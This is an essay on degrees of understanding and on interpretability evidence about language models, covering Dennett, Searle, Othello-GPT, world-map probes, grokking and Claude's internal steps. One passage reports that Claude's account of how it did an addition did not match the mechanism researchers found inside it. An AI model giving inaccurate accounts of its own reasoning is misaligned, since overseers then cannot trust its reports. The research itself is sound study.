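Daniel Dennett also described a series of levels, but thought the boundaries between them were blurred. He started from the idea that many things are competent without comprehending what they do. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he credits this idea to both Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Natural selection produced wings without understanding flight, and a computer can add without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thought that comprehension is built up out of competences, whereas people had usually assumed that comprehension must come first and produce competence.

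On this view, comprehension is rarely complete. Big Think quotes Dennett as saying that "there is no principled line above which true comprehension is to be found". His example is a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" and "sorta" understands what she is saying. She may know that her father helps people who are ill without knowing that doctors need training or that some never see a patient. Adults know more about doctors, but most only sorta understand *E* = *mc*².

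Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, discusses four grades of creature that he had introduced in earlier work:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes those whose behaviour doesn't work.
- Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
- Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test actions in an internal model, so a bad idea can fail without harming them.
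- Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools they get from their culture, above all words.

Dennett calls these grades caricatures and expects to find real animals in between. Rats, for example, can learn from a single bad experience to avoid food with a particular smell. This is faster than Skinnerian trial and error, but the rat relies so heavily on the smell that it is easy to trick. Dennett therefore calls this ability "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model", though it might look as if the rat had updated an internal model.

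Dennett thinks language develops in the same gradual way. Children use words before they notice they are using them, and comprehension slowly follows from the practice. If he is right, a language model's skill with words doesn't show that it comprehends them, but it could be the sort of competence that comprehension grows from. A model also fits the four grades poorly, because it has the words that mark the highest grade but didn't first act in the world as a Skinnerian or Popperian creature.

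Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees, but he recommended starting from the assumption that animals, even chimpanzees, lack human-level comprehension.

### Was there a first understander?

The evolutionary case for gradualism goes roughly like this:

1. Our earliest ancestors, which were single cells, understood nothing.
2. We understand some things.
3. In every generation, offspring differed only slightly from their parents.
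4. No slight difference could turn a creature that understood nothing into one that definitely understood something.
5. So there was no first creature that definitely understood something.

Dennett made the same point about mammals, using a puzzle from the philosopher David Sanford. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so it seems that the line of mammals must go back forever. But mammals descend from reptile-like animals through a long series of intermediate ones, and it would be pointless to look for the first mammal among them.

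The weakest step is the fourth, because small changes sometimes have sudden effects. A builder can add stones to an arch one at a time, but the arch can't stand on its own until the last stone is in place. If understanding depends on a mechanism that does nothing until it is complete, or on consciousness that is either present or absent, one small change could have produced understanding where there was none. A gradualist can reply that useless parts rarely survive evolution long enough for the rest of a mechanism to develop. Earlier versions of the mechanism were probably useful in some way, although that doesn't guarantee that they provided a little understanding.

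Even if we accept the fourth step, the argument rules out only a sharp boundary. There can still be clear cases on either side of a blurred one, just as some animals are clearly mammals and others clearly aren't. Training a language model also consists of many small changes, so the argument gives us a reason not to look for the one adjustment that made a model understand, but no reason to think that the finished model understands anything.

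### Searle's clear cases

In his 1980 paper on the Chinese Room, John Searle considered the suggestion that understanding has too many levels and degrees for a simple yes or no. He agreed that it comes in degrees but said that this made no difference to his argument. He understood stories in English well, stories in French less well, stories in German less well still, and stories in Chinese not at all. He held that a computer running a program, like his car and his adding machine, understood nothing, whereas his understanding of German was partial.

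Searle is right that understanding can come in degrees even if some things clearly have none, just as glasses can be more or less full and some are empty. To apply this point to a language model, though, he has to show that the model is a clear case of having none. Almost everyone agrees that adding machines are, but researchers asked in 2022 whether a text-trained model could ever understand language were split almost evenly. Searle therefore has to rely on the Chinese Room argument to show that the model understands nothing, and his remark about degrees adds no support to it. Similarly, Dennett's gradualism doesn't by itself show that a model has any understanding.

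Searle's view therefore combines degrees with a threshold, as Baumberger's does. Both set a condition a system must meet before it makes sense to ask how well it understands. Baumberger's condition is a commitment to a theory, which a system could adopt or give up. Searle's is original meaning, which he thinks no system can get just by running a program. Dennett thought nothing has original meaning in Searle's sense, so he did not treat it as a condition for understanding.

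### Which conditions can be partly met

Chen and colleagues argue that what makes understanding deep or shallow depends on what one takes understanding to be. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding means better or broader performance, including on unfamiliar cases and on questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Hills's list seems to require all six of its abilities, so it sets a threshold for each, with degrees above it. Baumberger is more lenient. He thinks people have a minimal grasp of a theory if they can follow other people's applications of it and put them in their own words, and a good grasp if they can apply it themselves. A model can also capture only part of a word's role, as when it connects "postage stamp" with letters but not with payment.

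On a causal-structure account, one model of a subject can be deeper than another because its principles are more basic. Chen and colleagues give the example that Newton's laws of motion are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's can be derived from them. By this standard, EQUATION's formula for falling objects is fairly shallow, and a system that could derive it from the law of gravitation would understand falling objects more deeply.

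It is less obvious how to measure a partial match with the world. Yildirim and Paul require a world model to match the world's structure in every state, so a model either passes or fails. Counting the states in which the match holds would relax this requirement, but it would ignore which states matter most. A weather model that was right in 90 states out of 100 might be wrong in the ten in which a storm was coming. Baumberger raises the related objection that accounts requiring an exact match of structure can't rank imperfect models. He prefers to measure how similar a theory is to its subject in the respects that matter for a given purpose. This allows for degrees, but we would again need to weight those respects.

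The requirement that a system use its internal model is closer to a threshold, because an internal model that is never used contributes nothing to understanding. But a system may use its model for some questions and not for others.

On a grounding account, a system can understand a subject more deeply by having more connections to it, or more direct or accurate ones. Chen and colleagues find it plausible that a system trained on images and text understands strawberries more deeply than one trained on text alone. They also ask about "student" models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger "teacher" and which are therefore one step further from any strawberry. If a student gives the same answers as its teacher, there is no reason on an ability-based account to think it understands less, though there might be on an account based on history. On Lyre's account, which has three dimensions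 of grounding, the student could be weaker in one and equal in the others. Some grounding conditions, however, are all-or-nothing. The accidental duplicate of a trained model has no training history, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory its states are not about anything, even to a slight degree.

If understanding requires experience, it could be deeper when the experience is broader or more intense, as with someone who has tasted strawberries as well as read about them. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a person who knows that the sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth may understand this much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. They suggest that the comparison might instead give the person a different kind of understanding, one that a system without consciousness could never have. A language model without experiences could still have a shallow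 understanding of the sun's size if the comparison only deepens what the person already understood. If the comparison adds a different kind of understanding, the model could understand the figure perfectly well in one way and not at all in the other.

Experiences can be more or less rich, but it is harder to see how a system could be partway between having experience and having none. A threshold is therefore most plausible on this account. Dennett rejected a threshold even here, because he thought consciousness, like comprehension, developed gradually out of simpler capacities.

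### Comparing models with young children

*Degrees of language understanding*, by Anastassova, proposes comparing language models with young children rather than with adults, the usual comparison. Children of four or five take a full part in conversations, although they don't yet understand everything that adults do. Anastassova suggests that a model might reach this first, minimal degree of linguistic understanding through formal linguistic competence (its command of words and grammar), even without functional competence (the ability to use language to get things done in the world). The paper doesn't yet report results.

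The comparison guards against measuring models by an idealised adult. But what a child understands first isn't necessarily the least that any system could understand. A four-year-old who hears "your cup is behind the teapot" can fetch the cup but can't summarise a rental contract, while a text-trained model can do only the second. Like A and B in the example above, each is ahead on a different dimension. We would need weights for these dimensions before we could say that the model understands less or more than the child.

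Yongho Choi's 2026 model of linguistic understanding has five axes: object, mode, depth, frame and biological constraint. In *From Multi-Axial Mapping to Dynamic Integration*, Avşar (2026) credits the model with moving beyond traditional philosophical accounts and clarifying the debate about AI, then discusses threshold conditions. With several axes, researchers can say where a child and a language model differ without deciding which understands more. People who agree with Searle would still object to treating biology as one axis among five, because they think a system without the right causal powers has no understanding at all.

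## Concepts, facts and world models found inside language models

Comparing a model with a child, or with another model, is easier when researchers can see what produces the answers. Since 2022 they have looked inside models for concepts, stored facts, maps and beliefs. Most of the models they studied were small ones trained for a single task or commercial ones that newer systems have overtaken. The results are therefore better evidence of what training on sequences can produce than of what the largest models of late 2026 contain.

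### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and identified millions of features, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz report that this feature was active for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions in other languages and for pictures. To check whether it responded to bridges or famous landmarks in general, the researchers looked at what made it most active. It reached its highest levels only when the input was about the Golden Gate Bridge itself.

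When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude turned conversations on any subject back to the bridge. When asked what its physical form was, the unaltered model said it had none, but the altered one said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables.

Raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum showed that the feature can drive what Claude writes about the bridge. This is weaker evidence that Claude relies on the feature in ordinary use, where it never gets near that level. The evidence would be stronger if switching the feature off made Claude fail questions about the Golden Gate Bridge but not about the Brooklyn Bridge.

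Some other features are surprisingly general. One for transit infrastructure responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. In 2025 Tarng and colleagues found a feature for eyes that responded to the colon in a typed smiley and to the lines of code that draw the eyes in a picture, so it was not tied to the word "eye".

However, a sparse autoencoder may not find the units that the model uses. Beckmann and Queloz list several known problems. A feature may stop matching its label on unfamiliar text. The autoencoder may split one of the model's features into several, or a general feature may fail to activate on cases that a more specific one covers. People may misread what a feature responds to, and some features are only statistical artefacts. Researchers have proposed remedies, but Beckmann and Queloz still describe the method's reliability as disputed. These doubts weaken the case for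 treating the millions of features as a catalogue of Claude's concepts more than they weaken the evidence for the bridge feature, which researchers tested individually.

### Facts, places and dates

To know where the bridge is, a model has to connect it with San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz explain how the network that follows attention in each layer could do this. Suppose a token's vector has a large component along the bridge's direction. Multiplying the vector by learned weights could then give

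0.9 × "in San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss",

where each phrase stands for another direction. The model adds the result to the token's vector, and later layers can use it. The numbers are only an illustration, but intervention studies from 2023 support the general picture. They also suggest that the model usually retrieves such facts at the words that name the subject.

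The same mechanism can handle negation by lowering the activation of a feature, such as the one for Los Angeles. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a feature for the year 1900 could block the link to San Francisco, since the bridge did not exist then, but they know of no test of this.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of place and time in Llama-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They used linear probes that estimate a number instead of choosing a category. The probes estimated the longitude and latitude of places from the model's internal activity, and plotting these estimates gives a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark also found features for particular historical periods.

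However, the researchers drew the map, and Llama-2 might hold a separate pair of coordinates for each city without ever using them to work out which cities are close together. One could test this by changing the model's internal state for Lisbon so that it encodes a location far to the east. If the model used the coordinates as a map, its answers about Lisbon's time zone, neighbours and distance from Madrid should all change to match.

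On a functional account, the bridge feature plays part of the role that a person's concept of the bridge plays, and how much of that role it plays depends on how many of the right links it has. Hills's list of abilities sets a threshold, and these findings don't show that Claude meets it, since someone can recognise the bridge and recite its opening date without being able to explain why it stays up.

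On a causal-structure account, the feature is weaker evidence of understanding, because neither it nor the stored facts represent how the weight of the bridge's deck pulls on the cables. Coordinates are more promising because distances between places are real relations, but they count as evidence only if the model uses them.

The feature's response to pictures goes a little way towards the direct contact that Harnad demands, and adds to what Lyre calls causal grounding, which comes in degrees. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead ask a yes-or-no question, whether training kept the feature because it carried information about the bridge. If it did, the altered Claude misrepresented itself as a bridge.

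Searle and Bourget could accept all of this and still say that Claude understands nothing. The altered Claude described itself as a bridge because researchers had held one feature at a fixed level, which is a reason for caution about trying to settle the matter by asking a model about its experiences.

### Othello-GPT

Unlike facts such as the bridge's location, the state of a board game changes with every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A square's colour can change many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

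Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. It had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They gave it neither the rules nor any information about which squares are next to each other. They trained one version on 20 million games generated by a program that chose legal moves at random, and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship version 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model.

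Li and colleagues also trained a model on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The model still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have succeeded just by memorising games.

They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. Linear probes, which classified each square as empty, black or white, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes that were small two-layer networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. On an untrained model, these two-layer probes were wrong about 25% of the time, so the probes' own computation could not alone explain their accuracy on the trained model.

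A sceptic could still doubt that the model represented the board. A suitable classifier could similarly find jet streams in the numbers that a climate model computes, even if no variable in the climate model stands for a jet stream. Beckmann and Queloz credit this comparison to a reviewer.

Li and colleagues answered this kind of doubt with interventions. They adjusted the model's internal activity until the probe's output for one square changed to the other colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The model averaged 2.68 errors per position without the intervention, because it was still predicting moves for the original board, and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered position, so it can't have appeared in training. The intervention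 reduced the average in these cases from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the board was easier to read than it had seemed, because the model classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for colour stayed at about 75%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a similar accuracy of 99.5%.

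A little algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then *c* = *mt*, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of *m* and *t*, but no weighted sum equals their product. The earlier non-linear probes had to multiply *m* and *t* themselves.

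The simpler code also made it easier to intervene on the model. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the model's vectors, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position. Adding the "empty" direction made the model treat a disc as if nobody had played it, with 0.02 errors per position.

The evidence that the model represents the layout of the board is weaker than the evidence that it represents the state of each square. Beckmann and Queloz reduced the probes' directions to two dimensions and found that neighbouring squares lay next to each other in a grid. But Li and colleagues had found a jumbled grid even in an untrained model, so the method may produce some of this order. Nobody has yet shown how the model uses the layout.

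Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of model on Othello moves, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of randomly generated games, each model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between about 3% and 6%. Prior training on language often slowed learning. The models' internal states were similar enough that a linear map could align one model's states with another's. The larger models in this study learnt Othello from millions of games, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot represents a board when someone mentions the game.

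On an ability-based account, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games understands which moves are legal about as well as anything could. This doesn't mean it understands how to play well, since random games contain no strategy. Millière and Buckner note that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out possible continuations to find a winning one. How much it understands therefore depends on whether we ask only about legal moves or also about strategy.

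Othello-GPT fits a causal-structure account particularly well. Changing one square in the model's internal board changes its predicted moves to match, even in positions that cannot occur in a game. These experiments nearly settle whether the model uses an internal board. How consistently it does so is a matter of degree, because late in the game it sometimes computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board.

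Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the model's states are really about the board, although the random games had no players and no physical discs. Harnad could object that the model has never handled a disc. But this seems a smaller gap than never having encountered a horse, because an Othello position is abstract and people can set one up with discs, on a screen or with pencil and paper.

Haugeland's chess player can't carry on after noticing a pawn where no pawn could be, but Othello-GPT, given an impossible board, continues with moves that would be legal on it. The comparison is a little unfair, since the model can only output its 60 move tokens and so has no way to object. Haugeland would deny that the model understands even if it could object, because nothing is at stake for it.

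### Good routes without a coherent map

A model's legal moves in a board game can be weak evidence that it represents the position on the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

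They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, the model should accept some continuations after one sequence but reject them after the other.

They applied these tests to models trained on directions for journeys in Manhattan. The start and end points came from real taxi rides, and a program supplied the turns from a map with 4,580 intersections. One model was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after each street's length was randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. All three gave valid routes at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

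The researchers tested how the models handled detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Same place treated alike (score out of 1) | Different places told apart (recall out of 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% of turns |
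|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 6% |
| Shortest with random changes | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 4% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The performance of the two models trained on shortest routes collapsed after a few detours. Even if the training routes never showed a driver recovering from a wrong turn, a driver with a map wouldn't need to have seen that, so the failure is good evidence that the models weren't using one. Probes found that both models carried information about where they were, but the models could not use it to recover from the detours, so finding a location inside a model isn't enough to show that it has a usable map.

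Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map that each model's routes implied. The resulting maps contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The best-known map comes from the model trained on random walks. That model handled detours well and still gave valid routes about half the time when the researchers overruled three-quarters of its turns, so an impossible map doesn't always go with fragile behaviour. To check whether occasional errors could explain the strange map, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own. The map they reconstructed from the altered routes was much closer to the real one.

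These maps come from the models' outputs, not from anything researchers found inside the models. They suggest that the model produces its routes without any single map, rather than from a particular wrong one. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa similarly described the model as in effect rebuilding Manhattan at every turn.

The Othello models fit the same pattern. The one trained on random games passed the two tests and handled forced changes of move, but the one trained on championship games failed. Random games and random walks cover many situations that experts and efficient drivers avoid, which probably makes a shared representation of those situations more useful.

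Vafa and colleagues also tested some general language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

### Kepler or Newton?

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Newton later explained why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would also move from prediction to explanation. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1).

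They then trained it briefly on a new task, giving the force on each planet. Someone who had grasped Newton's law,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

would need few examples, because the masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the distance *r* settle the answer. The model's forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that would summarise them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

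In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure largely to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token with a random starting vector. The model therefore had to learn which positions were close together, and it learnt this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't compute distances or forces.

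Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training. When the model's input included the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the input included only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse's dimensions less well.

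The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. If Δ*t* is the time between positions and **a** is the planet's acceleration, then

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**Δ*t*².

A model given only the planet's last two positions has few ways to succeed other than computing something close to **a**, the force divided by the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which show that the force can be read from the model but not that the model would apply Newton's law to a new task.

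Their reply does show that transformers can represent forces under suitable conditions. But good predictions alone weren't enough to make the model represent forces. With 100 positions, it predicted orbits more accurately than with two, but it represented ellipses better than forces.

How well the taxi and orbit models do on an ability-based account of understanding depends on which tasks we count. The taxi model trained on shortest routes is excellent at producing ordinary routes. Hills would also want it to handle related cases, such as a closed street, and it fails at those. The orbit model similarly predicts orbits but can't explain them.

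On a causal-structure account, the models trained on shortest routes have at most fragments of a map. The model trained on random walks is harder to classify, because Millière and Buckner leave open whether a world model has to be coherent as a whole. If it does, this model has no world model. If a partial match is enough, it has one that is fairly good for finding its way but poor for recognising that two routes lead to the same corner. A transformer that fits ellipses to orbits has a shallow understanding of them, by the standard on which Newton's laws are deeper than Kepler's.

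The taxi models also show that a connection to the world doesn't guarantee an accurate internal structure. Their training data came from real streets, but they didn't form a coherent map. Grounding theorists could accept this, since a state can be about Manhattan and still misrepresent it. In the Harvard article, the philosopher Cheryl Chen thinks genuine understanding takes more than a causal link. It requires being "embedded in the world", for instance by having felt the rain one talks about. On Searle's view, even a perfect internal map would not have given the model understanding.

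### Looking for beliefs

A model can represent the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in Los Angeles" without taking it to be true. The difference matters to philosophers such as Kelp, who think that understanding requires belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** the state should track what is true.
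- **Coherence:** it should be consistent. If the model treats a sentence as true, it should treat the sentence's negation as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state when it produces its answers.

Researchers trained early truth probes to tell true sentences from false ones, but the probes' judgements were incoherent. Millière and Buckner report that when Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on the negations of the same sentences, the probes did worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann suspected that the probes had learnt something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

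Doing worse than chance is informative, because a probe that had learnt nothing relevant would be right about half the time. Suppose a probe responds to how closely "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco" are associated and ignores the word "not". If it gives "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco" a 90% chance of being true, it will also give the negation about 90%, although the coherent answer is 10%. Such a probe will get most negated sentences wrong.

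These results show that the probes failed, but they leave open whether the models had beliefs. A better probe might find a state that handles negation, and that state would still have to pass the tests of uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein thought no method available in 2024 met the full standard.

Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2025) describe further problems with measuring how confident a model is. If researchers ask a model how sure it is, the number it writes depends partly on chance. If they ask the same question many times and count the answers, the result depends on a setting that controls how varied the model's output is. They could also use the probabilities the model gives to tokens, but those are probabilities of words, not of claims being true. When asked where a bridge is, a model might divide its probability between "San Francisco" and "California" because both are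 good answers, not because it is unsure of the location.

David Chalmers suggested in the same year that researchers look for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that function in some ways like beliefs and desires without having every feature of the human ones. This suits the evidence better than asking whether a model has beliefs exactly like ours. Most of the four conditions can be partly met, since a state could be more accurate about geography than about chemistry, or guide only some answers.

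An interpretationist like Dennett would count changes in a model's answers when someone rewords the question as evidence against belief, but would not count a failed probe. The more the answers change, the weaker the case for belief. On Kelp's account, a model without beliefs has no understanding, so the same evidence bears on whether the model understands at all rather than how much it understands. On Wilkenfeld's view, a model could understand an explanation through an accurate internal representation even if researchers never found a belief in the model.

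Grounding theorists hold that a probe can separate true sentences from false ones without showing whether the model's internal state tracks the facts or what people usually write about them. Common misconceptions would be a good test, because people often write them even though they are false.

Bourget distinguishes believing something from grasping it. He could therefore accept that a model meets all four conditions, and even believes the bridge is orange, but deny that it grasps what it believes.

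## Algorithms and reasoning steps found inside language models

The taxi and orbit models gave good answers without the structure that would explain them. In other cases, researchers have traced how a model gets from the question to the answer, most completely in a model that does only one kind of sum.

### Addition on a circle

In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around at 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 − 113 = 13. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. The model soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%.

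Researchers call such a late improvement grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for an alien kind of deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz report that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained model adds numbers by rotating around a circle. The circle has 113 steps of about 3.19° each, so 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. Turning through both angles gives 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the position of 13.

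The model represents each angle by its cosine and sine. If *a* and *b* are the two angles, it combines them using

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*.

For 55 and 71, the first line gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) ≈ 0.75, which is the cosine of 41.4°. The number 100 has the same cosine because it is equally far from zero in the other direction, so the model also needs the sine.

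The model then scores every possible answer by computing cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), where *c* is the answer's angle. The right answer scores 1 and all others score lower. But 14 is only one step from the right answer, 13, on this circle and scores 0.998, so a small error could make the model choose it.

The model avoids this by using several circles at once. Consecutive numbers are 14 steps apart on the first circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart on the others. On the 14-step circle, the answer 14 scores only 0.71, but 21 scores 0.998 because it is eight numbers after 13 and 8 × 14 = 112, one step short of a full turn. On the 35-step circle, however, 21 scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer, 13, totals 5 and 21 totals about 1.4.

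The researchers confirmed that the model relies on these circles by altering its output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies sharply raised the model's error, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

They could then look back through training for signs of the method. For about the first 1,400 passes, the model only memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually built the circles, but it kept its memorised answers and did no better on unseen questions. It then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen questions jumped. Training included a penalty on large weights. Once the circles worked, the penalty favoured them because they needed less weight than the memorised answers. Without this penalty or something similar, the models never grokked.

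On an ability-based account, the model came to understand modular addition when its accuracy jumped, whereas on a causal-structure account, most of the change happened earlier. Someone who had seen only the test scores might have thought that understanding arrived all at once, although the mechanism had been developing for thousands of passes through the training data.

Small transformers also grok modular multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they turn it into addition by treating each number as a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. If we arrange the numbers by their exponents, we can see that the model is adding on circles again. Its method had long seemed much messier than the one for addition, as if it used every frequency, but the paper shows that the mess came from the mathematical tool researchers had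 used to analyse it. So someone who finds no rule inside a model may just be describing its activity in the wrong terms.

### Steps inside Claude

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, was much harder to analyse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a partial copy of it out of 30 million more readable features. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how these features affected one another. Because the graphs describe the copy, they tested them by changing the same features in Claude itself. They got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes, so the examples show what Claude could do without showing how typical it was.

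When asked for 36 + 59, Claude estimated the size of the answer by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". In parallel, it worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the answer ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But a graph for this longer prompt showed the same two parallel estimates as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learnt to add and to explain addition through separate processes, and that it learnt to explain by imitating explanations in its training text.

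The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts that don't mention addition. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which Claude had to predict the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998.

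Another prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, consistent with memorisation, but it also showed two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two steps, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce California's capital.

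Anthropic researchers reported a larger test on newer models in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the internal direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. In one example, they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the answer that fit the new word the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

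Swapping the intermediate ideas worked at an earlier stage of the computation than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model represented the animal before the number. This is evidence against the possible objection that the "ant" direction already contains a little of the answer "6".

The researchers also checked whether one internal state could serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed a model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. They tried 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words, so either the model represents small numbers in some other way or it does not use these states to calculate with them.

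### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, even though it produces one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a first line of verse about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before Claude wrote the second line, which compared the character's hunger to a starving rabbit's. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote about a powerful habit instead and changed the earlier words to fit. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, though their method may have missed some.

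Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models, the smallest with a billion adjustable values. They changed each model's internal activity at the end of the first line to favour another rhyme. In one model, this changed the end of the second line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

To check whether the earlier words in a line lead up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second. They then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with.

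Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They used a second model to translate Opus's internal activity into ordinary language, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, and converted the edited text back into internal activity. Opus then wrote about a mouse or a house roughly half the time. Some of the lines were odd, which suggests that the change did not produce a complete new plan.

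These experiments refute the claim that language models never plan beyond the next token. The plans are short, though, and choosing a rhyme is much easier than planning a proof.

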